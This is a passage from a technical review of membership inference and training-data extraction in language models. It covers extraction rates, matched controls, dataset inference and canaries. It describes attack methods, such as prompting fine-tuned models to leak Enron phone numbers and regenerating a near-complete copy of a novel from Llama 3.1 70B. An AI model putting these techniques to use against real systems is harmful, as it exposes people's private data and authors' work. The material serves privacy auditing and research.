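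*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a stronger filter for fine-tuned models. It examines the tokens that the model predicts wrongly, where the researchers found the clearest signs of memorization. On a fully fine-tuned GPT-2, it detected 83% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The researchers suggest using it to filter extractions but did not test this. A suffix produced by greedy decoding contains no wrongly predicted tokens, so the test may have little evidence to use on the best-memorized texts.

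The same test detected only 1.5% of members after fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. Despite this low rate, training text can still be extracted from models fine-tuned with LoRA. Al Sahili and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune two models on Enron emails, then prompted them with the text before a phone number. Llama-3.2-1B completed 33.5% of the numbers that had appeared once and 73.6% of those that had appeared five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the figures were 44.8% and 94.4%. The models may have memorized some of the numbers before fine-tuning, since the emails have been public for years, but that would not explain the rise with repetition.

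### Scores for single tokens

A single score for a whole text can hide the part that matters. Tao and Shokri therefore calculate a membership score for every token:

score = log(probability in the target / average probability in the reference models) + D

D measures how far the target's predictions for all possible next tokens differ from those of the reference models. In a model fine-tuned on synthetic personal records, a text's average score was only weakly related to the average score of its private tokens, such as names and passport numbers. Some of the highest-scoring texts contained no private tokens. A high membership score can therefore come from ordinary wording and indicate little about the risk to a person.

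Averaging the token scores did not identify members of the fine-tuning data better than scoring whole texts. On news articles after one pass, the AUC was 0.836 for the average and 0.843 for the whole-text score. However, token scores show where in a text the gain occurs. They could also help with a contaminated benchmark item like Text C, whose average loss hardly changes but whose loss on the answer token falls by 0.81.

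Token scores bring membership inference closer to extraction because both then concern the same few tokens, such as the digits of a phone number. But a score reflects a gain in probability, so a token that rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 has a high score and is still unlikely to appear. Tao and Shokri leave extraction to future work, so nobody has yet shown that the private tokens with the highest scores are the ones a model will output.

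## Comparing open-weight models on seen and unseen text

Outsiders can rarely train reference models for a published model such as Meta's Llama, because they have neither its full training data nor enough computing power. They can instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to passages from its training data and to similar passages that were not in it. If the training passages get much higher probabilities, the model has probably memorized some of them. The comparison needs exact probabilities, so it works best with open-weight models.

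### From one attempt to a probability

The standard extraction test prompts a model with a prefix, usually 50 tokens long, from its training data and counts a success if greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 tokens exactly. Developers often report the success rate when they release a model.

A single token can determine whether greedy decoding reproduces a memorized suffix. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia-12B. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, then took the most probable next token when the correct one was second most probable, and never returned to the original text. With top-40 sampling, which draws each token from the model's 40 most probable, the probability of generating the whole suffix was 16.2%, or about one success in six attempts.

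They therefore replace the yes-or-no result with p, the probability of generating the exact suffix in one attempt. As before, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001, a 95% chance takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.999), or about 3,000 attempts. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is only 63%. For any small p, a 95% chance takes about 3/p attempts.

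Measuring p does not require making these attempts, because one pass of the model over the passage gives the probability of every token. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the results matched the formula. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a toolkit for privacy audits, includes this measure, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that do not generate text from left to right.

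The measured extraction rate depends on whether text is generated by greedy decoding or by repeated sampling. On 10,000 Enron emails from the training data, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of suffixes from Pythia-2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia-12B. With unlimited attempts, sampling would extract 9.04% and 16.07%. Pythia-1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding, but less under sampling for any number of attempts. The greedy rate can also overstate how much someone would extract by sampling only a few times. Sampling from Pythia-2.8B takes about 17 attempts per email to match the greedy rate with even odds of success on each email.

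The figures for unlimited attempts count every suffix that top-40 sampling could produce, however improbable, including some from unseen text, so they are not memorization rates. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, gave a probability above zero to 10.4% of 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles written after its training cutoff.

Hayes and colleagues compared their results with unseen text. With 500,000 attempts per email, Pythia-2.8B would have at least a 90% chance of outputting the suffix for 4.4% of the Enron emails, but for only 0.3% of a collection of emails it had not seen. That collection came from a spam-filtering benchmark and only loosely resembles an energy company's correspondence, so differences in the kind of writing could explain part of the gap.

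### Near-verbatim copies

An exact match fails if the model leaves out a space. One passage of *The Great Gatsby* contains a dash after the word "money", and Llama 2 70B tends to handle the space after the dash differently from the test copy. The model gives the exact suffix a probability below 0.001, but gives a nearly identical one a probability of 0.777. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports this example and defines near-verbatim probability as the total probability of all continuations within a few token edits (usually five) of the true suffix.

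There are too many variants to add up their probabilities directly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing one or two tokens in a 50-token passage already gives more than a trillion variants. Sampling is slow too, since a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

Their solution is a form of beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once. At each step, the program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each with the model's 40 most probable next tokens, and keeps the best 20 of the 800 results. After the last token, it keeps all 800 and adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped other continuations that close to the suffix. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

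The search is likely to find any 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.001, because such a continuation can differ from the model's most probable token at most nine times. Any token that is not the most probable has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would bring the continuation's probability below 0.001.

The table shows the share of 10,000 Wikipedia passages that counted as extracted from OLMo 2 32B.

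| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The usual test, in the top left cell, finds less than a quarter as many matches as the broadest one. All the rates were close to zero on 5,000 passages from after the training cutoff, so the extra matches are unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap between exact extraction and extraction that allows edits can grow with model size. On *The Great Gatsby*, allowing edits added 76 extractable passages for Llama 2 7B and 1,606 for Llama 2 70B. For 1,289 of those 1,606, the exact suffix had zero probability under top-40 sampling. Many edits involved spelling or punctuation, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the novel.

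### How much of a book a model holds

The rates so far are averages over many passages, but an author wants to know the rate for one book. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. They moved a 100-token window through each book in steps of ten characters, which gives about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. The first 50 tokens of each window were the prompt, and the 50-token suffix counted towards the book's coverage if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.001.

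Averages hid the most important cases. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. The next table gives coverage at stricter thresholds for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and for *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey.

| Model | Book | Probability of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
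| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3 but memorized very different amounts of it. Most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, even in Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers picked half of the titles by hand, including many popular ones, so the share of heavily memorized books in their sample is not an estimate of the share in Books3 as a whole.

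Coverage also depends on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. Testing only with short prompts can therefore miss most of what a model has memorized.

Every window starts with 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage does not mean that the model can output the book in one go. To test this separately with *Harry Potter*, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B only the characters "Mr. and Mrs. D", generated 50 tokens at a time with beam search, and fed the output back in as the next prompt. They otherwise intervened only to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would have stopped at the end of a chapter. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is identical. They describe this as an extreme case.

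To check the 0.001 threshold, they ran the same procedure where memorization of the book was impossible or very unlikely. Phi 4, a model that its developer did not train on whole copyrighted books, gave high probabilities only to famous quotations in the book they tested, such as a passage from the King James Bible. They also tested Llama models on four books from 2025. In one of these, a novel with about 62,000 windows, the highest probability for any suffix outside the copyright notice and popular quotes was about 10⁻¹⁶, 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold. The threshold was strict enough to avoid mistaking unseen text for memorized text, and far stricter than it needed to be.

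### Setting the bar with matched controls

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* derives the threshold from unseen text. Cooper and colleagues argue that a high generation probability is evidence of memorization only if comparable non-members rarely reach it. These controls must come from the same kind of source as the candidates (the passages under test), have the same format and length, and be selected in the same way. The tester then applies the same prompts, decoding and scoring to both groups.

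For a candidate and N controls, the conformal p-value is

p-value = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose four of 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate. The p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. To keep the false positive rate at 1%, the tester claims memorization only when the p-value is at most 10/1,000. At most nine controls can then score as high as the candidate or higher, so the threshold is the tenth-highest control score, which the candidate must exceed.

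If the candidate is an unseen text selected in the same way as the controls, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, however the scores are distributed. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10/1,000, or 1%.

With 99 controls, a candidate that beats every control still has a p-value of 1/100, or 1%, so the test cannot certify a rate of 0.5%. That requires at least 199 controls, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/200.

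The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of controls, but a particular set may give a threshold that is somewhat too high or too low. With 999 controls and a 1% target, the actual false positive rate would fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of such sets. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so someone who tests 5,000 unseen passages at 1% should expect about 50 false claims.

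A candidate below the bar gets no verdict, because a failed extraction does not rule out memorization.

### Short and long matches on Wikipedia

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 control passages from articles dated 2024, after its cutoff. Each prompt had 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, the model either reproduces a suffix or does not, so every reproduced suffix has the same p-value. The model reproduced 91 of the 10-token control suffixes, so the p-value at that length is (1 + 91)/5,001, or 1.84%, which the researchers call the false-positive floor.

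| Suffix length | Members reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the apparent extractions at 10 tokens would therefore be expected even if the model had never seen the text, but the test cannot identify which ones. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single control that the model reproduced, and that control contained older text the model had probably seen.

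Probabilities allow a fairer comparison of the two lengths, because the tester can set a separate threshold for each at the same false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is 0.95 for a 10-token suffix and only 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ for a 50-token suffix. After subtracting the false positive rate, 1.06% of members exceeded the threshold at 10 tokens and 2.64% at 50, so the longer suffixes revealed more memorization even though the model reproduces them less often.

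### Prompts that supply the answer

Matched controls also deal with a long-standing problem in defining extraction. In the first extraction study of GPT-2, researchers noticed that models will repeat a sentence on request, and ruled out such prompts. In the repetition test by Cooper and colleagues, a version of OLMo 2 32B trained to follow instructions copied 70.1% of members and 70.6% of non-members exactly. A successful copy therefore has a p-value of about 0.7, which is too high to count as evidence of memorization, so no special rule against such prompts is needed.

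In 2024, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed adversarial compression as a test of memorization. A program searches for a prompt, often meaningless to humans, that makes the model output a target sentence. If the prompt has fewer tokens than the target, the model counts as having memorized the target. The idea is that a model can expand a short prompt into a longer text only if it has stored the text.

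Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with two quotations. One was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing all the shots you don't take. It has 17 tokens, and the search found a 14-token prompt, for a compression ratio of 17/14, or 1.21. The other was a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. It has 23 tokens, and the search found a 22-token prompt, for a ratio of 1.05. Both quotations would count as memorized under the rule that any ratio above 1 is memorization, even though Brunson's could not have been in the training data.

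The Brunson prompt contained several words from the sentence itself, including "worst", "possible" and "scenario", and nothing in the search prevents this. A penalty for reused words might fix that case.

This single counterexample depends on a change to the method. In 11 of 16 runs, the researchers found that prompts the original program marked as successful did not produce the target under greedy decoding. They therefore counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 0.9. Under that rule, the chance of getting the whole Brunson quotation in one sample could be as low as 0.9²³, or 9%. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found no false positives in controls using random strings and recent news sentences, but they ran those controls only on Pythia models. The experiment shows that a ratio slightly above 1 is not enough evidence, but it does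 not give the method's false positive rate.

### A census of four books

The conformal test does not apply to a single book, because a book is not a random sample from a population. Neighbouring windows also share most of their text, so their scores are not independent. Cooper and colleagues scored every window of four books in Llama 3.1's training data and compared each book with a later one by the same author. They set the threshold at the highest probability in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

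First, they had to remove older text from the controls. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly seen. A single such quotation could raise the bar to nearly 1. They used an AI model to search for the sources of high-scoring passages, and a person checked every passage before removal.

The results below are for Llama 3.1 70B. The last column shows how much of the book still counts as memorized if the threshold is 100,000 times higher.

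| Book in training data | Later control | Bar | Share memorized | Share at the higher bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | one window | not reported |

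These thresholds are very low because they apply to the product of 50 token probabilities. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean of 0.38 per token, which is high for original prose. The earlier threshold of 0.001 requires a mean of 0.87.

*Killer Instinct* is a useful check on the method because it was in the training data, yet its scores were almost indistinguishable from the control's. Its single window above the bar is not evidence of memorization, because when two books are equally predictable and similar in length, each has about a 50% chance of containing the highest-scoring window. This kind of chance cannot explain coverage of 68.5%.

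### Memorized but out of reach

A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ may count as memorized, but in practice the model will not produce it by sampling. A 95% chance of producing it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

Cooper and colleagues therefore propose that text should count as "extractable memorization" only if it exceeds the threshold set by the controls and a stated procedure produces it with near certainty within a realistic number of attempts. For example, to have a 95% chance of appearing within 100,000 attempts, a passage needs a probability of about 0.00003 per attempt. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, and 18.7% with up to five token edits. Most of the 68.5% that counts as memorized is therefore not extractable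 in this sense.

The dividing line depends on the decoding method as well as the number of attempts. With beam search, which takes about as much computation as 20 samples, the model's single best continuation matched the text exactly for 6.1% of the book and nearly exactly for 13.6%. Some passages that beam search recovered would not have appeared in 100,000 random samples.

Even the 12.3% overstates what a reader without the book could obtain. The prompts are passages from the book, and someone who does not have it could not tell which of 100,000 outputs was the right one. Private data can be different because, as Hayes and colleagues point out, an attacker can often check a phone number or credit card number by other means, so one success among many failures may be enough. For this reason, they decline to set a universal limit on attempts and suggest that developers choose one based on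 the sensitivity of the data and how many queries an attacker can afford.

### Choosing the controls

The main weakness of this approach is that it depends on how well the controls match the candidates. A poor match can make the test miss real memorization or report memorization that didn't happen. The test misses memorization if some controls were in the training data, because they raise the threshold that candidates must exceed. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained older text. Removing them raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level, where the highest-scoring control sets the threshold.

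Controls cause more serious problems when they are harder to predict than the candidates, because they lower the threshold for claiming memorization and produce false claims. For example, a Wikipedia article from 2024 may contain new names and events that make it less predictable than an older article, even if the model memorized neither. The certified false positive rate of 1% or 0.1% would then be wrong, and the calculation would not show the error.

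Books are even harder to match. *The Secret of Secrets* has the same author and main character as *The Da Vinci Code*, but it appeared 22 years later, and the model cannot have learned its plot from reviews and summaries. Some passages of the older book could be easier to predict just because the model had seen descriptions of the plot. The Hubble experiments suggest that this effect is small, since models memorized popular books only slightly better than little-read ones once the researchers had removed copies of the text. The choice of threshold also matters less than one might expect. The 2025 novel in the earlier study, tested with longer prompts, reached a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. With that as the threshold, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* would still count as memorized.

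The threshold differs between models. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, it is 10⁻²⁴ in the 70-billion-parameter model and 10⁻³⁶ in the 8-billion-parameter model, so each model needs its own run on the controls.

For some texts, no good control exists. There will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to compare against, and the existing ones are almost certainly in every large training set. Cooper and colleagues suggest using a broader comparison, such as recent mysteries by other writers or a wide range of English prose, and wording the claim to match. A tester can also apply the highest threshold found for any comparable book, as Cooper and colleagues did when they applied 10⁻²¹ to all their titles. Neither method fully separates memorization of a Holmes story from familiarity with Victorian prose. Unpublished writing from the period would be a closer match if anyone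 could show that it had never been online.

Very short texts have a similar problem. Almost any sequence of one or two tokens appears somewhere in older text, so there are no true non-members for comparison.

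## Membership tests on models already trained

A model can reproduce only a small part of its training data, so researchers also use membership tests, which look for weaker signs that it was trained on a given text. LiRA does this by training many reference models, which few outsiders can afford. Cheaper tests need only the finished model. Research groups showed that several of these, which had impressive results in 2023 and 2024, had largely been distinguishing old text from new.

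### Scores that need only the finished model

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the simple loss test with several tests that correct for how predictable a text is. The zlib test divides the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Repetitive text has a low loss in any model, but it also compresses well, so dividing by its small compressed size offsets part of the low loss. Another test subtracts the loss that a different published model gives the text. That model should have been trained on similar but separate data, and most of the models they tried worked poorly.

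Min-K% averages −log p over the K% of tokens in a text with the lowest probabilities. A low average suggests that the model was trained on the text, because an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable tokens, and training on it raises their probabilities. The probabilities below are invented, with one token per word.

| | The | ferry | left | at | noon | with | nine | goats | on | board |
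|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| −log p | 1.61 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 4.61 | 6.21 | 1.20 | 0.22 |

The loss is the average of all ten values, 2.54. With K = 20, the test uses only "nine" and "goats", and the score is (4.61 + 6.21)/2, or 5.41. Suppose training on the sentence raises the probabilities of these two tokens to 0.03 and 0.02 and leaves the others unchanged. The loss falls by 0.34, to 2.20, while the Min-20% score falls by 1.70, to 3.71. An average over two tokens also varies more between texts than an average over ten, so the larger drop does not guarantee a better test.

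Wu and Cao (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models*, give the formula by which Min-K%++ adjusts each token's score:

(log p − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's possible next tokens at that point. The test then averages the lowest K% of these scores, and a high average suggests membership. After "nine", many nouns are plausible and each has a low probability. If μ is −6.5 and σ is 1.5, "goats" scores about 0.2, so it is an ordinary choice for that position.

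Most production models return only text. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests such models by giving them the start of a document and sampling many continuations. It measures how much of the true remainder each continuation covers, counting matching runs of at least L tokens, and combines these measurements into one score, for example by taking the highest. The test had an AUC of 0.64 for a version of GPT-3.5 on WikiMIA, a widely used set of Wikipedia excerpts. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) tried four other output-only tests on six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found AUCs of about 0.5. Both studies had to guess from dates which texts were members.

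### Tests that detected dates

WikiMIA takes its members from Wikipedia articles about events before 2017 and its non-members from articles written in 2023 or later. The training data of any model trained between those dates could include only the first group. This made the benchmark convenient when developers had stopped disclosing their training data. On WikiMIA, Min-K% reached an AUC of 0.74 for a Llama model with 30 billion parameters.

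Duan and colleagues checked such results on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile but not on its randomly chosen test portion. The table gives AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text.

| Test | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Zlib | 0.524 | 0.607 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

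Nearly useless tests appeared to work well when the only change was to use later articles as non-members, because new names and events make those articles harder to predict.

*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that "blind" methods, which never query the model, beat the best published membership tests on all eight datasets examined. On WikiMIA, the best published test detected 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. A rule based only on the dates mentioned in each text detected 52.3%, and a classifier that counted words detected 94.7%. Even on a dataset where the members were research papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March, checking for a few telltale words was slightly more effective than the best membership test.

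Matching publication dates does not always make members and non-members comparable. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) examined a set of Project Gutenberg books first published between 1850 and 1910. A word-counting classifier separated members from non-members almost perfectly because the site had changed its standard notices. The classifier still had an AUC of 0.89 after they removed the first and last tenth of every book.

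If a blind classifier succeeds on a dataset, that dataset cannot show whether a membership test used any information from the model. In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) checked this more directly by replacing WikiMIA's members with older Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had never trained on. Min-K% still separated the older text from the newer text with an AUC of 0.7, so it was labelling unseen text as training data because of the text's age.

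Filtering out non-members that overlap with the training data can create a similar problem. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared at most 20% of their 7-grams with the training data, the zlib test's AUC on GitHub code rose from 0.69 to 0.91. On code filtered this way, Meeus and colleagues' blind classifier reached 0.86, because the remaining files were unusual.

Researchers still use the flawed datasets. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) tests a new output-only method on WikiMIA, among other benchmarks.

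### What remains with better controls

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a Pythia model saved partway through its first pass over the training data. Text from before that point is a member and text from after it is a non-member. Because developers shuffle training data, only chance decided which text came first. Blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.51 on this split. Six membership tests on five models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly above 0.5. With standard errors of about 0.013, the experiment could have missed a true AUC of 0.52, but not one high enough to be useful for judging a single text.

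*OLMo-Detect* covers larger models and later stages of training. For nine kinds of text, it matches members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. Blind classifiers scored within 0.02 of chance on all nine. The AUCs below are averages over four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Mid-training is a later stage that uses smaller, higher-quality datasets, and post-training teaches the model to follow instructions.

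| Test | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.56 |

None of the 15 tests that need no labelled examples did better overall than zlib, one of the oldest and simplest tests. Three tests that learn from labelled members and non-members also did no better.

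Most of the difference between stages comes from purpose-built mathematics datasets, such as the school word problems of GSM8K. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.86 on these datasets and 0.59 on everything else. The number of copies does not explain the gap, since the AUC was 0.74 for members of one mathematics dataset that appeared about 1.5 times in the training data, but 0.62 for web pages that appeared nine times. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were no easier to detect than other text.

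The researchers also built a version with deliberately mismatched members. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the loss test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the zlib test's by 0.31. As in extraction tests, a poor match can make results too high or too low.

The AUC of 0.68 may be somewhat too high. *OLMo-Detect* applies its 13-gram filter to non-members but does not similarly limit how much members overlap with the rest of the training data. Duan and colleagues' experiment suggests that this difference makes non-members easier to identify, and a blind classifier that counts words could not detect it. Larger models and repeated texts may also help explain why the AUCs are higher than in *CheckMIABench*.

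*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* avoids this problem by assigning membership at random. The researchers matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then repeated the official mid-training of OLMo 2 1B with a randomly chosen document from each pair inserted. The released model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, serves as the control. For new documents inserted once, tests that didn't use a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

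Comparing the two models directly, which no outsider could do for a production model, raised the AUC to 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, this comparison detected only 3.8% of members, and the best variant, which set a separate threshold for each kind of text, detected 31.4%. A better formula is therefore unlikely to make a single exposure easy to detect in a model of this kind. Repetition made detection much easier. For arXiv papers, the comparison began to detect more than half of members somewhere between four and eight exposures.

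### Pooling many texts

A signal too weak to identify one text as a member can be enough to identify a collection. If training shifts members' scores by a tenth of the standard deviation between texts, the AUC is only 0.53. But with 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of √(2/1000), or 0.045 standard deviations. The shift is 2.2 times that standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large only about once in 80 trials.

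Maini and colleagues use this in a method called dataset inference:

1. The owner supplies suspect texts, which the model may have trained on, and held-out texts, which it cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
2. An arbiter splits both sets in half and computes many membership scores for the first halves. A simple linear model learns which scores best separate suspect from held-out texts.
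3. The arbiter applies this linear model to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like members.

The second step is necessary because no single score worked on every kind of text. With about 1,000 passages, the method distinguished training text from unseen text in every part of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1. When neither set was in the training data, all p-values were above 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 still allows a false alarm for one in ten clean collections, so a serious accusation would need a stricter threshold.

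The held-out texts must come from the same distribution as the suspect texts, because pooling also magnifies differences unrelated to training. If held-out drafts are slightly less polished than the published articles, and this shifts their scores by a tenth of a standard deviation, the test will falsely indicate that the model was trained on the articles. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) points out that authors rarely keep a suitable held-out set. It proposes generating one with a language model and then correcting for differences between generated and human text, so the result depends on how good that correction is.

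A test can work with a small collection if the texts are well matched. In the coin-flip experiment, 13 pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting training at the 5% significance level when the reference was the exact counterfactual model. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published model from just before mid-training. An outsider might have that last kind of reference for an open model, but rarely for a commercial one.

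Other methods are designed to work without token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) uses only a model's text output, but it can fail if the developer trained on less than half of the suspect collection. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model on part of the collection and measures how much the model's output changes on the rest. This requires the developer to let customers fine-tune the model.

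### Why proof for a single text is harder

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that no membership test can prove that a production model was trained on a particular text, because an outsider cannot estimate how often the test would flag that text in models trained without it.

Running the test on other unseen texts measures how often it flags those texts, which can differ from how often it would wrongly flag the disputed text. Suppose that half of all training runs without the disputed text would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while all other unseen texts always have a loss of 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 would wrongly flag the disputed text in half of those runs. It would never flag the other texts, so the false positive rate estimated from them would be zero.

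They also object to the usual sources of controls. Articles from just after a model's cutoff date resemble those from just before it, but the developer may have collected that source a year earlier, in which case neither group was in the training data. Unpublished drafts are less polished than published texts, and publishing a text also changes the rest of the web. If J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter", a model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published version a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry Potter.

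Their main solution is a canary, a random string that the owner plants in a text before publishing it. The owner draws the string from N equally likely candidates and puts it where no reader will notice it, for example in the hidden code of a web page. Later, the owner ranks all N candidates by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the string, then

P(the string is among the k lowest losses) ≤ k/N

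Suppose the owner picks the canary at random from 1,000 candidates and concludes that a model was trained on it only if its loss is among the ten lowest. The false positive rate is then at most 1%, however the model behaves, because only ten of the 1,000 candidates can rank in the lowest ten. Researchers had already proposed such strings, called "copyright traps", but without this ranking test.

Canaries cannot help with a book already in circulation, and a developer can remove hidden text before training. A single copy of the string may also leave too weak a trace to detect, as the Hubble experiments suggest, so an owner would probably have to repeat it on many pages. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.892 for less conspicuous canaries, but that figure comes from simulated trials, not trained models.

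Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. In one, the owner watermarks a text by favouring words from a secret, randomly chosen list, then checks whether the model also uses them unusually often. They cite evidence that this works when 5% of the training text is watermarked, which is far more than one author's share of a large training set.

The other is verbatim extraction. If a short prompt makes a model output a long and unusual passage, chance is a poor explanation, because plausible continuations vastly outnumber the prompts anyone tried. Nobody can count those continuations, so this argument does not give a measured error rate, but matched controls can, as they did in the Wikipedia experiment by Cooper and colleagues.

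### How far matched controls answer the objection

The conformal test ranks a text against controls, much as the canary test ranks a string against its alternatives. Its guarantee does not require retraining either, as long as the text and each control were equally likely to be the one under test. Zhang and colleagues agree that ranking solves the problem of the oddly behaved model when this condition holds.

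A publisher could meet the condition by holding back a random sample of its articles, although readers might still quote and discuss the published ones. A novelist who sues over one book cannot meet it, because nobody chose the book at random. The novelist may even have sued because the model's output seemed to draw on the book. The strength of the evidence then depends on whether the signal is larger than any remaining mismatch between the book and the comparison texts could explain.

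Membership scores can rise for documents the model never trained on. In the coin-flip experiment, a single insertion of an arXiv paper raised its average log-probability by 0.023 per token more than that of its uninserted partner. Papers that the researchers never inserted gained 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Someone who compared these uninserted papers with controls from another field could mistake the gain for evidence that the model had trained on them.

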